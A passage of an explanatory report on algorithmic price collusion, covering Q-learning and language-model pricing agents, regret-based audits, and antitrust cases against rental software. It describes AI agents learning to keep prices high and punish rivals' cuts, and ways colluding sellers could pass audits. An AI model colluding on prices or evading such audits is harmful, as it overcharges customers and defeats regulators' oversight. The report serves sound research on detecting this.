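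Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, point out that such studies cannot separate collusive strategies from better pricing models introduced at the same time. The comparison with monopolies helps, but a better model may benefit a station more when it has to predict its rivals as well as its customers. Adoption data can show what happened to margins when stations changed their software, but not what the software was maximising or whether two stations had bought the same program.

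### Agents that learn to punish

In a simulation, researchers choose the agents' objectives, so they can check whether the objectives inferred from prices are correct. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated competing sellers as simple learning agents that each set prices to maximise their own long-run profit. None had instructions to collude, a way to communicate, or any prior knowledge of the market.

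In the basic version, two agents sell similar products, each with a unit cost of 1. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first agent's share of potential customers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither agent. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each agent charges 1.47 and earns 0.223. If they maximised joint profit, each would charge 1.93 and earn 0.337.

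The agents use *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of how much each action seems to be worth in each situation. Here, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round, an agent updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry for the new situation)

The learning rate α sets the weight on the latest result, and δ is the weight on future profit. The agent usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks a price at random to learn more. With 15 possible prices, each agent's table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

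Calvano and colleagues measured the results with an index based on the agents' average profit:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (joint-profit maximum − Nash profit)

The profit index is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the joint-profit maximum. If both agents charge 1.70, halfway between the two benchmark prices, each earns 0.304 and the index is 0.71. It would also be 0.71 if both charged 2.14, which is above the monopoly price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Lee notes that the index becomes negative when prices are so high that too many customers leave. Lee therefore also reports a price index, but neither index shows why the price is high.

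The agents consistently learned to charge well above the Nash price, though usually somewhat below the monopoly price. If one agent undercut the other, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the old price. With three or four agents, prices were lower but still well above the competitive level.

An agent that cares only about its own profit would keep its price high if it expected its rival to punish a price cut. If both agents charge 1.93, one of them could cut its price to 1.66 and raise its profit from 0.337 to 0.412 for one round. If its rival responds by charging the Nash price in the next round, the most the first agent can then earn is 0.223, which is 0.114 less than it earned before the price cut. If it values next round's profit at 95% of today's, that loss is worth 0.109 today, which is more than the gain of 0.074, so one round of punishment is enough to make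 undercutting unprofitable.

An auditor who inferred from the high price that these agents were maximising joint profit would be wrong. A conduct test that treats each round separately could easily lead to this mistake, because joint-profit pricing would fit the high price better than one-round competition would. The error would matter if the market changed. Suppose a regulator fixed one agent's price at 1.93. A second agent that maximised joint profit would keep charging 1.93, but one that maximised its own profit would cut its price to 1.66 once it had learned that the first agent could no longer punish it.

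The experiment shows that simple agents can learn to collude, but not how often real ones do. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change a day, 100,000 rounds would take 274 years. Grondin and colleagues found that agents with different learning settings rarely reached an outcome where all of them earned more than the competitive profit. Giving an agent a second objective could restore such outcomes, so the agents' objectives mattered in that experiment.

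### High prices without enforcement

Economists call high prices collusion only when sellers sustain them by rewarding one another for keeping prices high or punishing one another for cutting them, which this report calls enforcement. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which learning agents restricted their output even when they had no memory and did not care about the future. Such agents could not have been punishing one another. They had probably failed to learn the best strategy, and more recent work explains several ways this can happen.

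An agent may stop exploring before it learns that undercutting is profitable. Suppose two Q-learning agents begin with every entry in their tables at zero, and both happen to charge a high price. They earn a profit, so the entry for the high price becomes positive while the entries for lower prices stay at zero. If the agents stop exploring then, they will charge the high price forever.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that this kind of lock-in has a positive probability for any number of firms. The lower bound on this probability comes from one scenario, in which every firm charges the same high price throughout the experimental phase, so it doesn't show that lock-in is common. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so two markets with identical agents and objectives could settle at different prices by chance.

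Chica and his co-authors adopt the term *genuine* collusion for high prices that agents sustain by punishing price cuts, and *spurious* collusion for high prices that persist because agents have not learned to undercut each other. Both may produce identical price records. Forcing an agent to cut its price could reveal the difference. Agents in spurious collusion would also show regret, because each could have earned more by charging less.

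A misspecified model of demand can also raise prices. Many firms estimate demand from their own prices and sales without including their rivals' prices. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells

10 − 2 × own price + rival's price

The Nash price is 3.33, and the price that maximises joint profit is 5. If the firms always change their prices together, a firm that raises its price by 1 loses only one sale, because its rival's increase sends one customer back. The firm concludes that its demand is 10 − price and charges 5. It is trying to maximise its own profit, but it mistakes the effect of both firms raising their prices for the effect of raising its own price alone.

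Partial correlation raises the price less. If the rival's price tends to rise by ρ whenever a firm's own price rises by 1, the firms' estimates are consistent with their sales at a price of 10/(3 − ρ). That price is 3.33 when ρ is 0, 4 when ρ is 0.5, and 5 when ρ is 1.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that the correlation can arise by itself. In its model, firms first choose prices independently at random, then repeatedly estimate demand and charge the price that seems best. If their early prices are similar and on the same side of the Nash price, the firms then adjust in the same direction. Their prices become correlated, so customers seem less sensitive to price and the firms charge more.

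Suppose all firms begin with the same average price, the early random variation is very small, and the process continues indefinitely. If the average starts between the Nash and monopoly prices, it stays where it is, but if it starts below the Nash price, it ends at the monopoly price. In the example, firms that began at around 4 would stay there, while firms that began at around 2 would end up charging 5.

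Baek and colleagues also simulated apartment rents in Greater Boston using Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of demand. Prices again rose above the competitive level under many conditions, including over realistic periods. Landlords with competing objectives could therefore set rents that resemble joint-profit pricing, although this doesn't show that the actual rental software made the mistake in the simulation.

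Some algorithms ignore rivals' prices and don't estimate demand. They try different prices and favour those that have earned the most. Baek and colleagues describe earlier studies in which two identical such algorithms, with no randomness in their choices or in demand, soon began charging the same price as each other. In the market above, each would learn that charging 3.33 earns 22.2 and charging 5 earns 25. Neither would learn that charging 3.75 while its rival charges 5 earns 28.1, because they never charge different prices. The same survey reports that another class of algorithms that ignore rivals' prices provably reaches the Nash equilibrium, so ignoring rivals does not always raise prices.

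How much sellers experiment can determine whether prices end up competitive or collusive. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that ignore rivals but keep adding random changes to their prices. If the changes shrink over time, the market may settle at any of many prices. Three simulations with the same demand, learning rule and schedule of experiments produced a nearly competitive price, a nearly collusive one and one in between. If the sellers keep experimenting enough, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium, because independent price changes reveal how customers respond to each seller's own price.

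Wu and Zeevi also doubt that high prices of this kind would last. In their model, a seller that includes its rivals' prices when it estimates demand earns more than one that ignores them. Every seller therefore has a reason to switch, and once they all do, prices become competitive. But sellers have less reason to switch if rivals' prices are expensive or impossible to observe. They also have to notice that they could earn more, and when prices are high, they may all think they are already doing well.

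### Why the law asks about agreement

The Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a high price alone does not prove an agreement. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities have focused on communication between competitors because it is hard to establish that collusion caused a high price. In most countries, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative does not break competition law, even if the software learns to coordinate. Those countries' laws therefore do not cover agents like those of Calvano and colleagues, which punish price cuts without communicating.

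The cases against RealPage depend on something closer to communication, since landlords gave the company private data and received recommended rents. Renters began suing in 2022, and the Department of Justice sued in August 2024. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court in the renters' case applied the *rule of reason*, under which a court weighs whether the conduct was unreasonable. It declined to treat the alleged scheme as ordinary price fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects, partly because the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, had not fully delegated their pricing to the algorithm, and had no way to enforce the scheme.

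No court has decided whether the software raised rents illegally. RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025 without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. Under the settlement, it may use only data that are at least a year old and may not model areas smaller than a state. Doane and colleagues report that a federal court has preliminarily approved 26 settlements with renters. Calder-Wang and Kim noted in February 2026 that cases brought by state attorneys general and cases against competing software companies such as Yardi were continuing.

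New York has gone further by banning algorithmic pricing in rental markets, and RealPage is challenging the ban on constitutional grounds. With a ban like this, authorities don't have to prove an agreement or infer an objective, but it also prohibits software that lowers rents in a recession. Clark and Ershov describe a narrower approach, in which authorities would identify and prohibit pricing rules that make collusion more likely. Authorities could look for such rules in a pricing algorithm's code, whereas human sellers can keep them in their heads.

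## What do one seller's or bidder's own records add?

Public prices show what a seller charged, but not what it would have sold at a different price. The seller's own records include every price its software tried and how much it sold each time. With these records, an auditor can estimate the seller's *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by acting differently. The auditor can then use this estimate to narrow down what the seller's objective could be, without assuming that the market is in equilibrium.

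### Two kinds of regret

Suppose a pricing agent charges 10 on half the days of the year and 12 on the other half. Its *best-in-hindsight regret* is the extra profit per day it would have made by charging the best single price all year. Its *calibrated regret*, also called swap regret, is the extra profit per day it would have made by replacing each price with the best alternative for the days it charged that price, such as 9 whenever it charged 10 and 11 whenever it charged 12. Both calculations leave rivals' prices as they were. Calibrated regret is at least as large as best-in-hindsight regret, because both replacements may be the same price.

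An agent in a Nash equilibrium has no regret, but an agent can also have low regret in a market that never settles down. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews simple algorithms that guarantee low regret whatever the other agents do. One of them gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the total it would have earned so far. If an agent uses this algorithm to choose among ten actions and learns after every round what each would have earned, its expected best-in-hindsight regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 3% of the largest possible payoff. Low regret is therefore a reasonable assumption for competent learning software, but less so for a repricer with fixed if-then rules, which may repeat the same mistake forever.

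### What is a click worth?

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) used this assumption in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* to infer how much a click is worth to advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Each search triggers an auction for ad positions on the results page. An advertiser pays only if someone clicks on its ad, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Its profit is v times its number of clicks, minus what it pays, where v is the unknown value of a click.

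The search engine has a record of every bid and knows the auction's rules, so it can rerun past auctions with one bid changed. Suppose a different bid would have brought an advertiser ΔP more clicks per auction, on average, and cost ΔC more. If the advertiser's regret is no more than r, then

vΔP ≤ ΔC + r

Every alternative bid gives an inequality like this one. If an advertiser has no regret and a higher bid would have won 0.1 more clicks for 0.5 more money, a click is worth at most 5 to the advertiser, since otherwise the extra clicks would have been worth buying. If a lower bid would have lost 0.1 clicks and saved 0.3, a click is worth at least 3, so v is between 3 and 5. With regret of up to r, v is between 3 − 10r and 5 + 10r, so allowing regret of up to 0.1 widens the range to between 2 and 6.

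Nekipelov and his co-authors use the term *rationalizable set* for all pairs of v and r that satisfy the inequalities. It is a feasible set in which both the advertiser's objective and its skill are unknown. Some records rule out perfect skill. For example, if the lower bid would have saved 0.6 instead of 0.3, perfect skill would require a click to be worth at least 6 and at most 5. The smallest regret that removes this contradiction is 0.05, which gives a v of 5.5.

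An auditor can use the method without knowing which learning algorithm the advertiser uses or what the advertiser believes about its rivals. But the auditor still needs some assumption about rationality, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest, because if enough regret is allowed, every value fits, including zero. The auditor must also assume that v stays constant and that the advertiser is maximising profit. An advertiser that told its software to buy extra clicks for up to 4 each would look the same as one that gains 4 from each click.

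### Advertisers and estate agents

The Bing data covered one week of bids from nine accounts in the same industry. Their bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, so software was probably setting them. For each ad, Nekipelov and colleagues picked the value that gave the smallest regret as a fraction of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Advertisers bid about 60% of this value on average. Around 30% of the ads in an account had almost no regret or negative regret, which is possible when an advertiser adjusts its bids well over time. For the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%.

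Nekipelov and his co-authors suggest that the software was still learning how to bid for the high-regret ads. The value of a click might also have changed during the week, or the advertiser might have wanted something other than profit, such as the most clicks possible within a budget. The researchers couldn't check the estimates because they didn't know the true values.

In *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017), Jalaly and two of the same researchers, Nekipelov and Tardos, later noted that this way of picking a value favours high values, because the same loss is a smaller fraction of a larger profit. If so, the Bing advertisers may have bid closer to their true values than the 60% figure suggests.

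Jalaly and his co-authors minimised absolute regret instead. They studied estate agents who bid for advertising on the property website Zillow without using bidding software. Zillow recommended a bid to each, but many ignored it. About half of those who ignored it would have had less regret if they had followed it. The researchers had assigned each estate agent the value that made their actual bids look best, so this finding is more secure than the estimated values.

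### A test with known values

To test how accurate such estimates are, researchers need bidders whose values they already know. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used an experiment in which 120 people played in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 simulated ad auctions, one every second, and players could change their bids at any time. The experimenters randomly assigned the players in each group values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. Half the players knew their value, and the other half had to work it out from their earnings.

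The play did not look like an equilibrium, because players kept changing their bids, and did so more often as the game went on. Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value as the one that minimised regret over the last 750 auctions, and compared these estimates with those from methods that assume equilibrium. The table gives the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the true value.

| Payment rule | Regret-based error | Equilibrium-based error |
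|---|---|---|
| Bidding the true value is always best | 23.4% | 23.4%, using the average bid |
| Bing-style rule | 25.5% | 28.9% or 30.6%, depending on the method |

The only statistically significant difference was between 25.5% and 30.6%. The regret-based method therefore did at least as well with weaker assumptions. It is also easier to apply because the same procedure works for both payment rules.

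All the methods did much worse for players with low values. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. Under the first payment rule, the estimates were off by about 13% for the highest-value players and 40% for the lowest. Jalaly and his co-authors had suggested that minimising absolute regret would solve this problem, but these estimates already minimise it.

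Low-value players bid too much, perhaps because they were frustrated at always getting the worst positions. Under the Bing-style rule, the method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. If these players wanted to win for its own sake as well as for the experimenters' payments, the estimates may partly reflect a real preference. Software doesn't get frustrated, but it can have other systematic biases that an auditor could mistake for a preference.

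The shape of the whole regret curve is also informative. Nisan and Noti got significantly better estimates by averaging all the possible values, with more weight on those with less regret. Hartline reports that a later regret-based method was better than classical methods at predicting how advertisers would bid after changes such as a shift in supply.

### Auditing a seller

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, adapt the method to test pricing algorithms, replacing an advertiser's unknown value with a seller's unknown cost. A regulator specifies a range of plausible costs, and the seller passes if its calibrated regret is low for at least one cost in that range.

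Unlike a search engine, a seller can't rerun the market to see what would have happened at another price. It can estimate this by choosing its prices partly at random. In each round, it records the probability it gave to each price, the price it charged and how much it sold. The auditor then divides the sales at each price by the probability of charging that price. Suppose the seller gives a price of 5 a 10% chance in each of 1,000 rounds, charges it 100 times and sells 40 units at that price. Dividing 40 by 0.1 gives an estimate of 400 units sold if it had charged 5 in every round.

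Random price changes are unrelated to what rivals charge or how many customers turn up. They therefore avoid the problem in Baek and colleagues' model, where firms misjudged demand because their prices moved together with their rivals' prices. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about rivals, not even how many there are.

The auditor calculates the seller's regret at every plausible cost, takes the lowest figure, and adds a margin for statistical error. This margin makes the seller responsible for providing enough data. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target regret.

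### Why calibrated regret is needed

An example from Hartline and colleagues shows how a seller can keep its price high without any best-in-hindsight regret. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

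| Seller 1's prices | Average profit per customer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.66 for others | 0.178 |
| Best single price, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.60 for others | 0.191 |

No single price would have earned seller 1 more, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. The profit it makes by recognising low-value customers hides the profit it loses by not undercutting its rival. Calibrated regret reveals this loss because the auditor can replace 0.66 with 0.60 and leave 0.30 unchanged. The auditor doesn't need to know seller 1's private information. If the seller charges different prices based on that information, calibrated regret tests whether each price was a good choice.

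Calibrated regret is needed even if no seller has private information. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market where one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm that favours whichever price would have earned the most in total so far. The other seller can manipulate this algorithm into charging high prices a substantial fraction of the time. Both then earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, yet each seller's best-in-hindsight regret shrinks to zero.

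Such manipulation is possible because long-run totals adjust slowly. In a simpler game that Hartline describes, a leader changes its behavior halfway through. The follower keeps choosing actions that did well in the first half long after they stop being profitable. An algorithm with low calibrated regret evaluates each action it takes separately, so it detects sooner that an action has become a mistake.

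If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, which rules out keeping prices high through threats. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) similarly finds that algorithms with no calibrated regret always satisfy its condition for avoiding collusion, while algorithms with no best-in-hindsight regret may not. This supports testing for calibrated regret, the stricter of the two. But auditing one seller is not enough, because Hartline, Wang and Zhang note that a rival can manipulate even a seller with low calibrated regret into charging high prices, and only the rival would fail the audit.

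### Prices the seller never charges

The 2024 audit requires a seller to give every possible price some chance in every round. This would exclude many competitive sellers, such as one that charges 2.99 but never 3.00. The 2025 version removes this requirement. For any price the seller never charges, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it used. This is the worst case, since raising a price shouldn't increase sales.

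Suppose a seller with a cost of 4 never charges more than 7, and at that price sells 0.3 units per round, earning 0.9. If 8 is also a possible price, the auditor assumes that the seller would still have sold 0.3 units at 8 and earned 1.2. The seller may know that its customers would leave at 8, but nothing in its records shows this. To pass the audit, it may have to charge 8 occasionally and lose some sales.

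Hartline and colleagues prove that every audit that reliably fails sellers with high regret has this problem. They also show that an auditor who lacks the price probabilities can estimate them from how often the seller charged each price over a short period, as long as the algorithm changes its behaviour slowly.

### How much data does the audit need?

Both versions of the audit are guaranteed to be accurate after

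T = 2 log(2k²/α) × (kp/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds. Here k is the number of possible prices, p is the highest of them, r is the target regret and α is the permitted chance of error. The smallest probability the seller gives to any price it uses is π. With this much data, a seller whose regret at its true cost is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. (In the 2025 version, both statements refer to the worst-case regret.)

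Suppose there are ten prices up to 1, the target regret is 0.01 and α is 5%. If the seller gives each price at least a 5% chance, the formula requires 7.3 billion rounds, and the seller must choose completely at random in half of them. If each price has at least a 0.1% chance, the seller chooses completely at random in only 1% of rounds, but the formula requires 17 trillion rounds. A seller that experiments less loses less profit, but its records are much less informative.

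These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang hope better analysis will reduce them. For now they recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales. Two years of daily prices would be far too little data.

Random error can also make regret look too high. An auditor who searches the data for the most profitable price change will find some changes that would have paid off only by luck. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) avoids this error by finding the best change in one half of the data and measuring its benefit in the other half.

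### The cost problem

The most serious weakness of the audit is that a seller keeping its price high can look like a competitive seller with higher costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang show this with simulated Q-learning agents in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The agents, which had no memory of past prices, competed for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. They usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. Their profits were 0.169 and 0.122, compared with 0.159 and 0.114.

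The audit estimated seller 1's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost of 0.1, but at only about 0.003 assuming a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who considered 0.3 plausible would not.

When seller 2 charges 0.65, seller 1 sells to a fraction 0.94 − p of customers at any price p up to 0.65. If seller 1's cost is c, its profit per customer is (p − c)(0.94 − p), which peaks at p = (0.94 + c)/2. With a cost of 0.1, its best price is 0.52. A price of 0.60 is best if its cost is 0.26. More data would not help, because the seller's records would fit the higher cost even if the auditor knew demand exactly.

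The simulation compared the estimated regret with the threshold without allowing a margin for error. With 19 possible prices and random choices in only 1% of rounds, the formula would require hundreds of trillions of rounds instead of a million. Under the full rules, this seller would have failed for lack of data, whatever its costs were.

In the earlier example, two sellers faced a price equal to 12 minus their total supply, and each offered 2 units. If each unit costs 4, a seller could have raised its profit from 8 to 9 by offering 3 units, so its regret is 1. If each unit costs 6, its regret is zero. Two agents that maximise joint profit at a cost of 4 would therefore pass any audit that allowed a cost of 6, given enough data. The audit tests whether a seller's behaviour is consistent with maximising its own profit at some plausible cost, so a pass doesn't establish that this is the seller's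 objective.

Narrowing the range of costs makes the test more informative. A regulator could do this by inspecting the seller's invoices, and a company that supplies pricing software could do it by recording the cost each customer enters. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost never changes. A competitive seller could fail the audit if the wholesale prices it pays rise and fall, because no single cost would fit all the prices it charges.

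### What passing and failing mean

Hartline and colleagues call a seller that passes the audit *plausibly* non-colluding. The audit would miss an agreement among sellers to act as though their costs were higher, or to ignore information that would lead them to charge less. It can also miss coordination that appears only in the correlation between agents' actions. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, simulated agents that coordinated through a shared random signal had calibrated regret no higher than that of competitive agents whose individual actions followed the same distribution.

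A pass also applies only to the period the records cover. Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin to choose between a competitive algorithm and a collusive one, and the coin selects the competitive one. The seller passes, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang argue that it should. They prove that no audit of the data alone can measure the regret of the whole procedure, including the coin toss. This may not matter to a regulator concerned with past harm, but a pass could badly mislead an auditor who wants to predict the seller's future behaviour.

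Failing doesn't prove collusion either, because a seller can also fail by following a bad pricing rule or keeping too few records. According to the 2024 paper, good algorithms are easy to obtain, and sellers can modify them to produce the necessary records with little loss of profit. A regulator could therefore require every seller to pass without proving that those who fail are colluding. The sample sizes above make this argument less convincing for most markets today.

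### Comparison with public prices

The table compares the data behind each approach with the public prices that most auditors have.

| | Public prices | Search engine's records | Seller's own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Posted prices | Every advertiser's bids | The seller's prices and their probabilities |
| Results | None | Clicks and payments | The seller's sales |
| How the auditor works out what other actions would have earned | A model of demand and costs | Rerunning the auctions | Random price changes |
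| What remains unknown | Demand, costs and conduct | The value of a click and the advertiser's regret | The seller's cost and regret |

A seller's own records remove the need for a demand model, which was a major source of uncertainty in the tests of conduct based on market data, but the seller's costs are still uncertain. Bidders' records have a similar advantage over auction prices alone. An observer who sees the prices but not who won can learn at best the distribution of values. But the seller has to cooperate and keep honest records. Hartline, Long and Zhang suggest using cryptography to prove that the seller drew its prices from the probabilities it reported.

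Even honest records and a known cost don't show why a seller has regret. Calvano and colleagues' agents have regret when they charge high prices, because either could earn more in the current round by undercutting the other. Agents that have never learned to undercut also have regret.

An agent that keeps its price high because it fears punishment may have no *policy regret*, a measure of regret that accounts for how rivals would have reacted to a different strategy. Hartline, Long and Zhang don't accept this as a defence, because they regard high prices sustained by fear of punishment as collusion. This choice makes sense for a regulator who wants to prevent high prices, but a seller can then fail the audit even if its only objective is its own profit.

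## What does testing the agents directly add?

To find out why an agent keeps its price high, an auditor has to put it in a situation that the seller's records don't contain, such as one where a rival has just cut its price.

A price history shows an agent's choices only in the situations that occurred. Suppose two agents choose among 15 prices each day, and each looks only at the pair of prices from the previous day. Each agent's policy then has to cover 15 × 15 = 225 situations. If both agents charge 2.00 every day for two years, the history shows their response to that one situation hundreds of times, but it doesn't show how they would respond to the other 224, including the ones that would follow a price cut.

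### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu fill this gap by pausing a simulated market and saving everything that could affect what happens next, including the price history, the agents' notes to themselves and the random numbers that will determine their later choices. They then run two copies from that point, one unchanged and one in which they force an agent to charge either 10% less for a single round or whatever would earn it the most in that round. Because both copies use the same random numbers, any later difference between them should come from the forced price.

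Suppose both agents were charging 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the altered copy and 1.81 in the untouched one, it has fully matched the cut, and its response is 1 per unit. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0.

An agent may lower its price after a rival's cut without trying to punish the rival. The pricing market, taken from Calvano and colleagues, has a unit cost of 1, a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. An agent that cares only about the current round does best there by charging 1.69 when its rival charges 2.00, and 1.61 when its rival charges 1.80. It would therefore lower its price by about 0.37 for each unit of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu look for a response larger than this, and calculate whether the agent that cut its price gained or lost over the following rounds.

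The test itself is checked in several ways. Agents that care only about the current round serve as placebos, because they have no reason to fear later punishment. Multiplying every amount of money by ten checks for fixed habits, since an agent that understood the market would also multiply its price by ten. Finally, the test should detect agents that are known to punish. A language model told to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a round at the Nash price responded by 1.72 per unit, and the Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues responded by 1.30. The cut lost money in both cases.

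The test can also miss punishment. In a trading market where agents saw only the total of everyone's orders, agents told to punish were triggered by random trading and showed no significant response to a real deviation.

### The same profits with and without enforcement

The most important comparison involves copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Tran and Yu trained the copies by reinforcement learning, rewarding each one only for its own profit and counting each round's profit as worth 90% as much as the previous round's. Some copies trained against a tit-for-tat rival, which charged the agent's price from the previous round. Undercutting this rival won customers for one round and then lowered both prices, so the agent learned to keep its price high.

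Other copies trained against a rival that charged the monopoly price but cheated in about half the rounds by cutting its price by 10–25%. These copies learned to match each cut in the next round.

Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows results from the first training run of each kind, except for the last row, which covers all the runs.

| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against the cheating rival |
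|---|---|---|
| Price both copies charge | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit index | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Response to a 10% cut, per unit | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect on the profit of the agent that cut, as a share of one round's Nash profit | +39% | −18% |
| Runs in which the copies enforced high prices | 0 of 3 | 4 of 9 |

An auditor with only prices and profits could not tell the two pairs apart. The first agent had learned to be deterred by retaliation but not to retaliate, so either of its two copies could have undercut the other and kept the extra profit. Copies of the second agent would have retaliated. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, both still charged 2.00, and the test correctly identified which one was enforcing the price.

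The enforcement is weak. An agent that cuts its price from 2.00 to 1.80 raises its profit from 0.333 to 0.421. In the next round, it returns to 2.00 while its rival charges 1.80, and its profit falls to 0.237. The loss of 0.097 is only slightly larger than the gain of 0.088. Cuts of 5% or less were profitable even though the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money.

Nine runs are also too few to estimate how common enforcement is. The four successes are consistent with a true rate from 14% to 79%, and two of the four were narrow. In three other runs, the copies held a high price and matched cuts, but a 10% cut was still profitable. In the remaining two, prices fell to cost or below.

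### Habits and anchors

Some agents that look strategic are following fixed rules. When Tran and Yu trained the same small model against copies of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50. The Nash markup was 0.47, so its prices looked like those of a competent competitor. But it ignored price cuts, and when all amounts were ten times larger, it still added 0.50. The Nash markup was then 4.73, so its profit fell to 11% of the Nash profit.

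Q-learning agents can enforce high prices in one market but not in another. In Tran and Yu's trading market, informed traders know what an asset is worth, but large orders move the price against them, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to the cartel's level. Yet when one of them traded more, the other did not respond, and the deviation was profitable. The agents traded little because of a flaw in how they learned. Random trading sometimes made a large order look unprofitable, and they then stopped trying it. The effect disappeared when the learning rule also updated the agents' estimates for orders they had not placed.

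In the pricing market, Q-learning agents do punish undercutting, but they also cut their prices by about as much after a rival *raises* its price. They seem to react to any departure from the usual pattern.

Language models that had instructions but no training in these markets mostly followed pricing rules that didn't depend on market conditions. Phi-4 charged about 1.86 for a product that cost 1, close to the monopoly price. When all monetary amounts were multiplied by ten, as in a change of currency, it charged about 14.3, slightly below the Nash price of 14.7. An auditor could therefore have classed the same model as collusive or competitive depending on the currency. The change of currency also moved the price index of six of the seven open models that Tran and Yu tested with their own instructions.

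Language-model traders made a similar mistake. A trader's best order grows in proportion to the amount of random trading, which helps hide the order. But when random trading was four times as heavy, two copies of Qwen3-8B raised their orders by only about 16%, so the same pair seemed far more aggressive than competitors when random trading was light and more restrained than a cartel when it was heavy. Two of 140 tests on language-model traders with no instruction to punish showed a significant response, about as many as chance alone would produce.

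A number in the prompt can override the price a pricing policy has learned. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained policies, and 12 of them then charged exactly 1.34 in at least 90% of rounds.

### Do language models punish price cuts?

These tests change the interpretation of earlier evidence. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw up to 100 rounds of history and could leave plans and insights for themselves. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or explain how demand worked. In 42 runs, they quickly reached prices above the Nash level.

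The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Both versions gave long-run profit as the top priority, but one included an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while the other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales volume. The first version led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

Fish and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that the agents used or feared punishment. First, a statistical analysis found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's earlier price up or down, with an effect that faded over several rounds. Second, the researchers ran an experiment in which they reset the simulation, replaced the plans in an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked it for a new price. Across 3,024 tests, prices rose by 0.039 on average, compared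 with a markup of 0.93 at the monopoly price. This is good evidence that worrying about price wars leads an agent to charge slightly more, but it does not show that the rival would have started one.

Tran and Yu found that the statistical pattern can arise without punishment. They gave the same instructions to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but told it to consider only the current round. Its prices followed its rival's past prices twice as strongly as GPT-4's had, although it had no reason to punish and charged close to the Nash price. When the same model had the long-run goal, it responded to a forced price cut no more strongly than an agent maximising current profit.

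GPT-5.2 was the one exception among the nine prompted models Tran and Yu tested in the pricing market. It matched 10% cuts in full, with an average response of 1.01, and some of its written plans contained an explicit rule to match a competitor's cut immediately. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2. The results may differ partly because Tran and Yu ran only 100 rounds, and prices in two of their sessions were still falling at the end. They did not retest GPT-4, so it is unknown whether the agents in the original experiment would have punished a cut.

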